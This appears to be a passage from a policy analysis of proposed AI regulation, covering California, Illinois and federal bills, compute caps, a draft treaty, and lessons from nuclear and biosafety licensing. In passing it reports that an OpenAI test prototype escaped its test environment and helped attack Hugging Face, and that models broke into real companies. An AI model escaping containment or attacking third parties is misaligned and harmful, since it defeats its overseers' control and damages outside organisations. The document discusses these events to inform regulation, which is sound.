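California's government now wants to go further. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). The resulting recommendations, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), call for safety standards set by the state, independent testing during training and after release, wider incident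 reporting, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. Newsom has signed laws to create a register of AI auditors and a framework for organisations that verify AI safety, but SB 53 still doesn't require an audit.

Illinois will require developers of the largest models to undergo an audit from 2028. Under the engrossed bill, auditors would see unredacted documents, could have no financial stake in the developer, and could not accept a fee that depended on the result. The developer would still choose and pay them. They would assess whether the developer had followed the law and its own framework. The law firm Cooley (2026) expects them to examine whether the developer's safeguards work in practice.

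An auditor could still find that a company had fully complied with a weak framework. A New York State Senate bill, *An Act to amend the general business law*, would require the state's new AI office to set minimum standards for frameworks by 1 July 2028.

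## Proposals to license models or limit how compute is used

The state laws mostly let a frontier developer choose its own safety limits. Three proposals in Congress would let the federal government block a dangerous model, and one would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve. A new California bill would cap the share of compute that a company can devote to AI research, which would affect how the company uses a datacenter long after it opens.

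### Three federal proposals

All three federal texts are recent. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she first introduced with a Republican in July 2026. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released their SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, which republishes official press releases. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

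Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and give the government power to block dangerous models. They differ in how much they require before a model is in use.

| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
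|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | One Democrat | One Democrat | Two Democrats, one Republican |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Main requirement | Approval before release | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Tests before internal use or release, against government standards |
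| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator imposes them |

The duties concern advanced models, so at Abilene they should fall on OpenAI.

MONITOR is the only one of the three with a full licensing system, under which a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. Under SAFE, models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The difference would matter most if the regulator were short of staff. A model that had not been examined would have to wait under MONITOR but might be released under SAFE, unless the final text required a completed test before release.

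SAFE is stricter than MONITOR about models that stay inside the company. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer's own staff used it, whereas MONITOR's approval applies at release. The OpenAI prototype that helped attack Hugging Face would not have needed MONITOR's approval, because OpenAI never meant to release it. SAFE might not have prevented the attack either, since the models escaped during a test. SAFE's evaluators would have needed authority over how the company isolated its test environment as well as over the results.

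SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could have used such a rule to claim its losses from OpenAI without waiting for a regulator to act.

### Private verifiers or government evaluators

MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that check a developer's work. A June 2026 discussion draft that preceded FRONTIER did too, and would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body and successor to the AI Safety Institute, license the verifiers. Developers would have faced civil penalties of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

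Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, which promotes this approach, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. In a statement on the earlier FRONTIER Act, reproduced by Capitol Releases, Freedman favoured a competitive market of verifiers who are held accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also reward the verifier that passes the most models, particularly if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, as they will in Illinois.

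Private assessors may also have too few customers to sustain much of a market. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on another proposal that used private assessors, counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that, with so few, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent. SAFE takes this approach, but the government would need to hire people who can evaluate models that only a few companies know how to build.

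The technology trade group NetChoice objected that the June draft's audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets. An evaluator who works inside a laboratory every day would see more of those secrets than a visiting auditor. Congress could address much of this objection by making disclosure a crime and limiting where evaluators may work afterwards.

### What the revisions changed

FRONTIER's sponsors have changed how the bill would affect state law. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the earlier version, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It based duties on the developer's size and sought uniform national rules for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

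The June draft, called the Great American AI Act, would have counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue was above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Because of this trigger, the start-up in the previous section, with $3 billion and no sales, would have had no duties as a frontier developer under the draft, though it has some under California's law.

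That draft would also have overridden many state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the override made it harmful on balance. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September Senate negotiators were still working on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block models, and an override of state laws.

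None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. SAFE's sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). So a state could limit research compute even if Congress chose not to.

### Eighteen months before most of SAFE begins

The Secretary of Commerce would get emergency power to halt dangerous models almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. A company could build and open a new datacenter in that time, since Crusoe took 16 months from clearing land at Abilene to running the first building.

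A second problem is that the evaluators might not be in place when the Secretary gains the emergency power. Jacobs describes that power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". To use it well, the Secretary needs to know what a developer is training and how the model behaves. In the first 18 months, the Secretary would depend on state incident reports, voluntary disclosures and whistleblowers for this information. Congress could bring the reporting duties forward, since a developer can describe its largest models and clusters long before the government has written a testing standard.

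Congress also has yet to pass any of these proposals. SAFE is still a draft, and the two introduced bills, like the moratorium bills, will lapse in January 2027 if they aren't enacted.

### Limits on the growth of capabilities or inputs

SAFE would be the first of these bills to address the speed of AI development directly. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". It could also require a specified level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster.

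Compute is an input to development, so CAISI could limit how much of a datacenter's capacity a developer used to build frontier models. On the most natural reading, the limit would apply to the developer, not the datacenter. OpenAI might have to hold its research compute at a fixed level, but Crusoe could keep building and Oracle could keep installing chips if the extra capacity served customers. The limit could still affect construction indirectly, because lenders would be less willing to finance a campus whose main tenant could not use it for research.

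Suppose CAISI let a developer increase its research compute by 50% a year. A company that used the equivalent of 400,000 H100s in January could use 600,000 the next January, regardless of which sites housed the chips. If better algorithms also tripled what the company could achieve with each chip, its effective research capacity would grow by a factor of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. A limit on compute alone would therefore let the company's research capacity grow much faster than 50% a year.

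A limit on capabilities would take account of better algorithms, but CAISI would first have to define and measure those capabilities. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so they could break the limit by accident. A developer could also keep its measured results low by testing the model badly. A compute limit is cruder, but a company knows how much compute it plans to use before it starts training.

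### Federal practice without a licensing law

Federal review of new models is officially voluntary. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg Government column by the sponsors of the June draft, reports that President Trump's June 2026 order disclaims licensing and asks developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Yet Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

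A voluntary review can work like a mandatory approval if no developer will release a model against the government's wishes. The public then has little way to tell why officials cleared one model and delayed another. A statute could set the grounds for refusal, give developers a right to appeal, and keep the reviews going under a president who did not want them.

An accord of September 2026 added outside audits. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Meeting the deadline will show only that a company has an auditor. The audit's value will depend on what the auditor is allowed to see and what happens after a bad finding.

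A review before release also does little to slow development. During a 30-day review, OpenAI could perform another 10^27 FLOP if it used all of Abilene for training at 40% of peak speed. That is enough for ten training runs of 10^26 FLOP. To limit that work, the government would have to regulate how the company uses its clusters.

### California's bill on research compute

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in California on 7 December 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary that endorses the bill, describes a monthly report and several kinds of limit:

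- a cap on the proportion of a developer's compute that goes to AI research and development;
- a minimum that the developer must spend on safety and security;
- a delay before the developer can use a new model for AI research;
- possible limits on how fast capabilities advance, and even on how far.

The government would adjust the limits over time. The delay is meant to address recursive self-improvement. If a developer had to wait two months before using a new model for research, people would have that time to look for faults before the model influenced its successor. Progress would slow by less than two months per generation, because the previous model could continue the research in the meantime.

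An auditor could check a compute report by starting with the total. A cluster equivalent to a million H100s has 720 million H100-hours available in a 30-day month. The developer's scheduling software records which jobs ran on which chips, so the hours for research, customer service, maintenance and idle time should add up to 720 million. The auditor could compare that total with the cloud provider's bills. Omitting a large project would leave hours unaccounted for, so a company that wanted to hide one would have to put it in the wrong category.

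Developers might be tempted to mislabel jobs, because the categories overlap. When AI agents write code for a developer's researchers, the chips are running inference, but the purpose is research. The same is true of much of reinforcement learning. A workable rule would therefore have to classify jobs by purpose, and officials would need access to enough project records to check. The safety minimum has the same problem, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can improve both its safety and its sales.

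Because the cap is a proportion, a company could use more compute for research if it also added compute for other purposes. Suppose a developer has two clusters, each equivalent to a million H100s, and uses one for research and one for customers. Moving half of the second cluster to research would raise research's share from 50% to 75%, above a 60% cap. But if the developer then added 500,000 H100-equivalents for customers, research would use 1.5 million of 2.5 million, or 60%. A cap meant to slow research could therefore give the developer a reason to build another datacenter. An absolute limit on research compute would avoid this.

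The cap could also treat similar research programmes differently. A company with 100,000 research chips and 900,000 chips serving customers would have a research share of 10%, while a newer company with the same number of research chips and no customers would have a share of 100%. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, has mixed feelings about SB 27 partly because of its fractional caps, according to Mowshowitz.

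California's Department of Justice and Attorney General Rob Bonta co-sponsor SB 27 and a companion bill, AB 1. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53 by placing evaluators inside frontier developers, lowering the model threshold to 10^25 operations and treating recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Both bills carry out recommendations from Governor Newsom's administration and in places go beyond them.

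California may have trouble applying these proposals outside the state. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from farms that keep pigs in very small spaces, even though most of the farms were in other states. A cap on research at Abilene would be harder to defend unless California tied it to something sold or done in the state. California has a better argument for regulating OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, than for regulating a company based in Texas.

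### A treaty to register clusters and cap training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligent AI a likely cause of human extinction, has proposed much tighter limits. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips and keep its chips in monitored facilities. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

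The numbers fit together in the same way as those in Biden's 2023 order, but on a far smaller scale. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would perform about 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s:

- time to 10^22 FLOP ≈ 18 days
- time to 10^24 FLOP ≈ 5 years

An unregistered cluster just below the registration threshold would need years to break the training ban. A cluster of just seven Abilene chips would have to be registered, and the whole campus could reach the banned level in about 42 minutes. Registration alone would not prevent that, so inspectors would have to verify how the chips were being used.

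The cap on each run would not limit the number of runs. MIRI's draft treaty deals with this partly by banning research that would advance superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. This ban is much more intrusive than a chip register because it would have to cover even algorithms discussed on a whiteboard. Without the ban, better algorithms could eventually make a run below 10^24 FLOP dangerous.

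The draft would keep existing AI applications available, and it has the advantage of covering China as well as the United States. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Moving half a cluster to research

Suppose OpenAI used all of Abilene to serve customers, then moved half of it to research on 1 March. No new hardware would be delivered, and the site's power use might hardly change. At 40% of peak speed, the research half would perform about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP over 30 days. OpenAI could use that to train 100 experimental models with 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP each, all below both the European threshold and the American state thresholds.

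| Proposal | Would officials learn of the change? |
|---|---|
| Sanders moratorium | No. Its quarterly reports cover sites, water, power and jobs, not the workload. |
| MONITOR Act | Not from the approval process, unless OpenAI later sought to release a resulting model. |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Probably not, because it concentrates on evaluating models. |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Possibly, through evaluators inside the company. Almost certainly if CAISI had limited research compute. |
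| SB 27 | Yes, in the report for March. |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes, if its monitoring worked, and it would prohibit all 100 experiments. |

Oracle would probably notice first, because internet traffic from half the campus would fall when that half stopped serving customers. But Oracle might assume that OpenAI had moved those customers to another site, and none of the federal proposals depends on what a landlord or cloud provider notices.

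Even the monthly average under SB 27 could understate a change made partway through a month. If OpenAI moved the chips on 16 March, the average research share for the month would be about 25%, although the share had been 50% since that day. A developer could also run many experiments for a week and then return to serving customers, which would keep the monthly average low. The state could prevent this by asking for the highest daily share as well as the average.

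Officials would still have to decide whether the change was dangerous. The 100 experiments might be part of a search for a more capable model, or they might test ways to make an existing model safer. Evaluators would learn from a compute report which questions to ask, but someone would then have to look at the experiments to answer them.

### Objections and replies

Reviewing a model before release would delay it and cost the developer money. At its rate of spending in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would spend about $1.5 billion on compute during a 30-day delay. Its loss would be smaller than that, because it could keep selling its older models and use the chips for other work. The delay would be harder on users who needed the new model, for instance to fix a security flaw before attackers found it. An approval law could include a faster process for limited release to such users.

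Another objection is that regulation protects the largest companies, which can best afford lawyers and auditors. Mowshowitz replies that the California bills meaningfully restrict only frontier laboratories, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. This is a good answer for a small company that never approaches the frontier, but a weaker one for a new company trying to catch up, which might face a proportional research cap before it had any customers.

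Large companies have not simply asked for strict rules to keep others out, and they may gain more from a weak national law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and said it could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. The next month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published principles for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks depend heavily on how developers build AI, including whether they are willing or required to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

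A more basic weakness is that testing can show that a model is able to help with a cyberattack but can't rule it out. A model that doesn't help in a test may do so with better tools or instructions, so an approval could give false confidence. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that a requirement to pass evaluations is only as strong as CAISI's capacity, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

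One response is to study the problem before writing permanent rules. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a federal testing programme to give Congress evidence for later regulation. The Energy Department would evaluate whether systems could reach superintelligence and would have 360 days to recommend permanent oversight, which could include licensing. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI praises the bill for taking superintelligence seriously and notes that its options include nationalisation. The 360-day timetable made more sense in 2025 than it does now, after a summer in which models broke into real companies.

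Because the tests are weak, there is also a case for duties that do not depend on predicting a model's behaviour. A developer can isolate its test environments, protect its weights and report its use of compute even if nobody can yet prove that a model is safe. Liability for harm to third parties would give it another reason to take care. A cap on research compute would allow more time to improve the tests, but it would also restrict some of the research needed to do so. SB 27's minimum for safety spending partly addresses this problem.

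Opponents also warn that limits on American companies would let China catch up. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that it may be good for the US to start with its own companies. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones and could steal American algorithms and weights, so slower American progress would give them less to copy.

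That argument holds only as far as Chinese progress depends on copying. A Chinese company with enough chips and good researchers could keep improving its models while American companies waited, and the American lead would shrink. Export controls on those chips would make the limits safer for the United States. Limits that the government could loosen if a rival came close would also be easier to defend than a fixed cap. But American officials would need reliable information about clusters in China, which they have no right to inspect.

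## Nuclear plants and high-containment laboratories: approving the building and its use separately

A licence for frontier models would apply to datacenters that investors had already paid for, and officials might hesitate to leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle. Regulators of nuclear plants and of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have faced the same problem, and have approved the building first and its use later.

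### A permit to build, then a licence to run

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company needed a construction permit to build a nuclear plant and, once the plant was finished, an operating licence to run it. Before granting the licence, the Atomic Energy Commission had to find that the plant would adequately protect public health and safety. The Act did not specify how sure the Commission had to be of the plant's safety before construction began.

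In January 1956, the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fairly new type of reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission issued a provisional permit that August, although its own safety advisers were noncommittal at best. Three trade unions challenged the permit, and the case reached the US Supreme Court as *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961).

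Under its regulations, the Commission could allow construction only if it had enough information for reasonable assurance that a reactor of that "general type" could run safely at the site. Before allowing operation, it had to be satisfied with the final design. The Commission conceded that nobody had yet shown that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a serious radioactive release. It expected research to settle the question before the plant started operating.

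The majority accepted this approach. Justice William Brennan reasoned that reactor technology was changing fast, and that engineers might solve open problems during construction. The company was building at its own risk, because the Commission could not consider the investment when it decided whether to grant the operating licence. Even with a licence, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in stages, with a public hearing at each step.

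Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, doubted that a regulator could ignore the millions a company had already spent. By then, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be responsible for a "white elephant". Senator Hubert Humphrey had given the same warning when Congress debated the Act in 1954. Industry witnesses had complained that a company might build a reactor and then be unable to run it, but Congress left that risk with the company.

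The plant, known as Fermi 1, received its operating licence in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, with no known harm to the public. The accident is weak evidence for Douglas's argument, since a regulator that ignored the investment might also have missed the fault.

### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) received a construction permit for its Shoreham plant in 1973. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to require an adequate emergency plan before a new plant could operate. In 1983 Suffolk County's legislature voted 15 to 1 that the county could not be safely evacuated, according to Newsday's *Nuclear plants not clean energy*. LILCO finished the plant in 1984.

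The county and the state refused to help with emergency planning. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so it could judge a plan written by the utility alone, and in April 1989 it voted 4 to 0 to let Shoreham run at full power. Shoreham was the first US plant licensed on the basis of such a plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*.

By then LILCO had agreed with New York State not to run the plant. The company would sell the $5.5 billion plant to the state for $1, and in return it could raise its electricity rates every year for a decade. The plant had operated only in low-power tests between July 1985 and June 1987. The NRC calculated that the tests used about as much fuel as two days at full power.

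Those tests still contaminated the plant, and the decommissioning plan in the NRC's *Notice of Issuance of Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* included dismantling the reactor vessel and the contaminated systems. Starting a plant in stages gives a regulator more information before full operation, but at Shoreham even the first stage made the plant more expensive to abandon.

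In 1961 the Supreme Court's majority relied on the company bearing the risk. At Shoreham, customers bore most of the cost, which had reached $6 billion by 1994, according to Newsday. A regulator may find it easier to refuse a licence if only investors will lose money.

### Whether sunk costs sway regulators

Shoreham partly fits Douglas's prediction, since the NRC relaxed its rule when finished plants had no local emergency plan. But the old rule also let a county in effect veto a plant by refusing to plan for an accident, which gave the NRC a reason to relax it regardless of the money already spent.

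In other cases, however, the NRC held up plants late in construction. In 1982 it halted safety-related work at the Zimmer plant in Ohio over poor quality control, although the owners said the plant was about 97% complete. They later converted it to burn coal. In January 1984 an NRC licensing board refused to license the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois, also over quality control, but approved it later that year after further inspections.

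Even a regulator that ignored the money already spent would approve most finished plants, because companies usually try to fix the defects it finds and the owners of a hopeless project may give up before a formal refusal. Counting approvals and refusals therefore would not establish whether sunk costs influence regulators. Sunk costs may have more influence on which remedies a regulator considers than on whether it approves the plant. It can ask for another site before a plant is built, but afterwards it is more likely to look for a repair or a new emergency plan.

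### The combined licence of 1989

The NRC tried to settle safety and environmental issues "before plants are built, rather than after". Its rule of 18 April 1989, published in the Federal Register, created three new approvals. A company could have a site approved in advance, a designer could have a standard reactor design certified, and a builder could get a single licence to construct a plant and, if it met the conditions, operate it.

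The public could still ask for a hearing just before operation, but only on limited issues, chiefly whether the plant met the standards set in its licence. One commenter wanted no hearing at that stage, while others accused the NRC of shutting the public out. The NRC replied that people could raise most of the same issues earlier. NRC (2007) notes that the new approvals supplemented the two-step process, which remained available.

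A combined licence reduces the problem that worried Douglas, because most of the safety review happens before the company spends most of the money. But the regulator must be able to judge the plant from its design. For reactors very different from existing ones, the NRC expected to require tests on a prototype before certifying the design.

Early approval also does not guarantee that the plant will be finished. In 2017, the owners of two partly built reactors in South Carolina abandoned them, even though both had combined licences.

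A regulator could grant an AI datacenter something like an early site permit, but not a combined licence covering its future models. To get a combined licence, Abilene's builder would have had to submit a model that nobody had yet designed. Design certification might still work for parts of the building that change less, such as secure storage for weights, isolated test networks, and equipment that records how the chips are used. A builder could then use an approved design at several sites.

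### Three controls on laboratories

A laboratory is more like a datacenter than a reactor is, because nobody designing one knows which experiments scientists will want to run there in ten years. American rules therefore treat the safety of the room, permission to hold a pathogen and permission to do a particular experiment as separate questions.

Biosafety levels describe the room and how people work in it. They run from 1, for the safest organisms, to 4, for highly lethal ones such as Ebola. The federal court judgment in *Allen v. National Institutes of Health* (Saris, 2013) describes the level 4 rooms in Boston University's laboratory as structurally isolated from the rest of the building, behind airlocks whose doors cannot open at the same time. Air flows inwards and leaves through two filters that each catch at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across. If the filters worked independently,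 at most about one such particle in 11 million would get through both.

A pathogen's containment level is a poor guide to how far the disease might spread. Saris cites scientific advisers who explained that pathogens are assigned to level 4 because they are deadly and untreatable, not because they are the most infectious. The 1918 influenza virus and the original SARS virus are level 3 pathogens, and both can spread through the air. Compute thresholds are a similarly poor guide to the risks of small, specialised models.

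The second control is a federal list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents. Laboratories that hold them must register, and the researchers who use them must pass security checks. Even a registered laboratory needs federal approval before certain experiments, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, if the resistance could make the disease harder to control.

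Universities also have biosafety committees that review individual projects. Boston's public health commission adds a local approval for work at levels 3 and 4.

### Boston University's laboratory

The project changed after the first official filing, much as Abilene did. In 1999 a partnership linked to the university proposed two research buildings, a parking facility and a helipad in Boston's South End, without mentioning a high-containment laboratory. In September 2003 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded $128 million to build one there. The draft environmental report covered traffic, wind, shadows and glare but did not discuss the research, according to the state's highest court in *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority* (Spina, 2007).

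The final report did include a hypothetical accident in which someone dropped a container and released ten billion anthrax spores. It calculated that the most exposed person outside would inhale 0.0024 of a spore. But anthrax does not spread from person to person, so the example left out contagion, the main difference in danger between a crowded neighbourhood and a remote one.

Residents sued, and in August 2006 a state judge ruled that officials had acted arbitrarily in accepting the report. Nobody had studied the release of a contagious pathogen or considered a less crowded location. The state's highest court agreed in December 2007, holding that even an unlikely release deserved study if the damage would probably be severe. One justice agreed with the result but warned against stretching environmental law to cover every concern about a project. Applying the ruling to a future AI model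 would stretch that law much further.

The 2006 ruling did not stop construction, according to Boston University's *Judge's remarks irk BU biolab opponents*. The builders finished the laboratory in 2008, and the NIH completed a new risk assessment in 2012. The agency could not list every future experiment, so it studied 13 pathogens that differed in how they spread and how many people they killed. These included the original SARS virus but not SARS-CoV-2, a then-unknown virus that the laboratory later studied.

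The assessment ran to 2,700 pages and found that the risk to the public was very low. In its *Supplemental Record of Decision* (2013), the NIH confirmed its funding for the building but did not commit to supporting any specific research there. The university committee and the city would still have to approve each project at level 3 or 4.

Permission to use the laboratory came in stages:

- Level 2 work began in 2012 and level 3 work in 2014, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories*.
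- Federal officials approved level 4 work in December 2016 after more than two years of review, according to Boston University's *NEIDL Researchers Present Case for Next-Level Research*.
- The city gave final approval on 6 December 2017 (BU Today's *NEIDL BSL-4 Lab Gets Green Light* (2017) reported the decision).
- The first Ebola samples arrived in August 2018, according to When and Where in Boston's *National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories is built*.

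The building had stood mostly empty since 2008, according to The Boston Globe's *BU Lab will Begin Studying Deadly Viruses* (2017), so regulators clearly had not rushed to protect the investment. The money already spent may have had more influence on the location. The new assessment compared Boston with a suburban and a rural site, but by the time the NIH finished it, the laboratory already stood in Boston and the university had sold the suburban site. The assessment found that the risk was generally slightly greater in Boston.

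The court still accepted the comparison as useful, since the NIH could have refused to fund the university's laboratory if it had preferred a suburban site. The NIH seems very unlikely to have refused over a slight difference in risk when that would have meant starting again. The finished building in Boston probably did more to protect the choice of site than to speed up permission for the most dangerous work.

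### The coronavirus experiment of 2022

Five years after the laboratory received its last approval, a dispute arose over one experiment. University researchers put the spike protein of the Omicron variant on an earlier strain of the COVID-19 virus to learn why Omicron was relatively mild. Gillum and Vogel (2022) report that the hybrid killed 80% of the mice in one test, while Omicron killed none. The university said the researchers had not made the virus more dangerous, because the earlier strain had killed all the mice.

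The work took place at biosafety level 3. The university's biosafety committee and a city health board had approved it, according to Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?*, but federal officials had not reviewed it in advance. The rules at the time required extra review of research funded by the federal health department if researchers could reasonably expect it to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or virulent.

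It was unclear whether federal money had funded the work. Lauer (2022), the NIH official responsible for outside research, asked why the paper had acknowledged five NIH grants. Waters (2022), the university's associate provost for research, replied that the university had paid for the experiment. NIH money had helped develop the method for making modified viruses and had bought two of the instruments. Waters argued that the paper should not have listed three of the five grants, because the experiment was outside their scope.

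People also disagreed about whether the researchers should have expected a more dangerous virus. An NIH official said the agency would have wanted to discuss the plans in advance, according to Live Science's *Lab-made COVID-19 hybrid sparks controversy*. But CBS News reported that the Food and Drug Administration had decided its own similar research did not need the extra review. Experts told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) that the Boston proposal should have had a more rigorous evaluation, although some scientists thought it would have passed.

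The rule could therefore treat the same experiment in the same room differently depending on who paid for it. Boston University's *February 2023 IBC Meeting Minutes* (2023) record a discussion of how to include pending federal recommendations in the university's own reviews. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the federal policy and plan for risky research done without federal money.

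Conditions on federal land or loans would leave a similar gap for AI, and a rule based on what researchers could reasonably expect would be hard to apply to a model's abilities. A better trigger would be a fact that the developer knows in advance. OpenAI knew before its July 2026 hacking test that it had switched off safeguards, so a law could have required a review of such tests without anyone having to predict an escape.

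### Applying the comparisons to AI

AI companies have drawn on both regimes. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the most capable AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. But that agency's inspectors mainly check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, while national regulators license reactors. The comparison therefore supports international inspection of chips more than approval of each model.

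Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set out AI Safety Levels modelled loosely on biosafety levels, with stricter security and safeguards for more dangerous models. The level attaches to a model, so it can apply wherever the company holds the weights. The company decides which level a model needs, and no body like Boston's health commission has to approve the work. Siméon Campos objected in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that the policy did not define acceptable risk clearly enough.

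The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject licensing more generally, arguing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licences could not stop capable models from spreading and would concentrate power in a few companies. Their objection is strong against licensing meant to keep a technology scarce for decades, but weaker against licensing meant to make the few companies at the frontier test new models before the same abilities become cheap.

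An AI datacenter also differs from both kinds of building in ways that affect where an approval should attach:

| | Nuclear reactor | High-containment laboratory | AI datacenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use known at the design stage? | Yes | Only in general terms | Often not |
| When can the main danger begin? | When the reactor starts | When a pathogen arrives or someone creates one | During training, testing or use |
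| Other uses if officials refuse approval? | Few | Research at lower levels | Serving existing models, other computing |
| Can the danger continue elsewhere? | Mainly through a release of radioactive material | Yes, if an infection spreads | Yes, if someone copies the weights |

Refusing permission for one use is easier when a facility has others. Without permission to run, the Shoreham nuclear plant was worth $1 to its buyer, whereas Oracle could still rent out the chips at its Abilene datacenter to serve existing models if a regulator blocked a training run. A regulator that can refuse one workload without closing the building should face less of the pressure that Douglas described.

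Delay is a bigger problem for datacenters than for laboratories. Boston University's building was still useful after nine years, but AI chips would be long out of date after the same wait. If the chips on a campus cost $30 billion and lost their value evenly over five years, each month they sat completely idle would waste $500 million. A second approval would therefore need firm deadlines, and the developer should be able to apply while construction continues. The first permit should also state that it does not authorise every later use, so that lenders can account for the risk.

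Nuclear law also offers a precedent for requiring approval before the dangerous activity starts. LILCO needed permission even for its low-power tests. Approving an AI model only at release would leave training and internal testing uncovered. A regulator could instead approve a large training run in stages and require tests before the developer added more compute, much as the Atomic Energy Commission planned to approve increases in reactor power. Those tests could miss abilities that appeared only later in training, so the developer would still need to isolate and monitor the model throughout.

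Neither regime fully addresses copying. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which someone could copy in about 13 minutes over a 10 Gbit/s connection. A refusal that covered only one building would therefore do little to stop the model from being used.

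## Which triggers keep working when the technology changes

In January 2027 New York and Illinois will start applying a threshold of 10^26 operations, which President Biden's executive order introduced in October 2023. Since then, developers have learned to get more capability from each operation, and chips have become cheaper and more efficient. Other triggers use a site's power, a chip's speed, a cluster's FLOP/s, a model's tested capability or a company's size, and some of these become outdated faster than others.

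### More efficient algorithms

Researchers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, so reaching a given level of ability takes less compute over time. If training a model takes 10^26 FLOP this year and training an equally capable one takes 10^25 next year, a 10^26 threshold covers only the older model.

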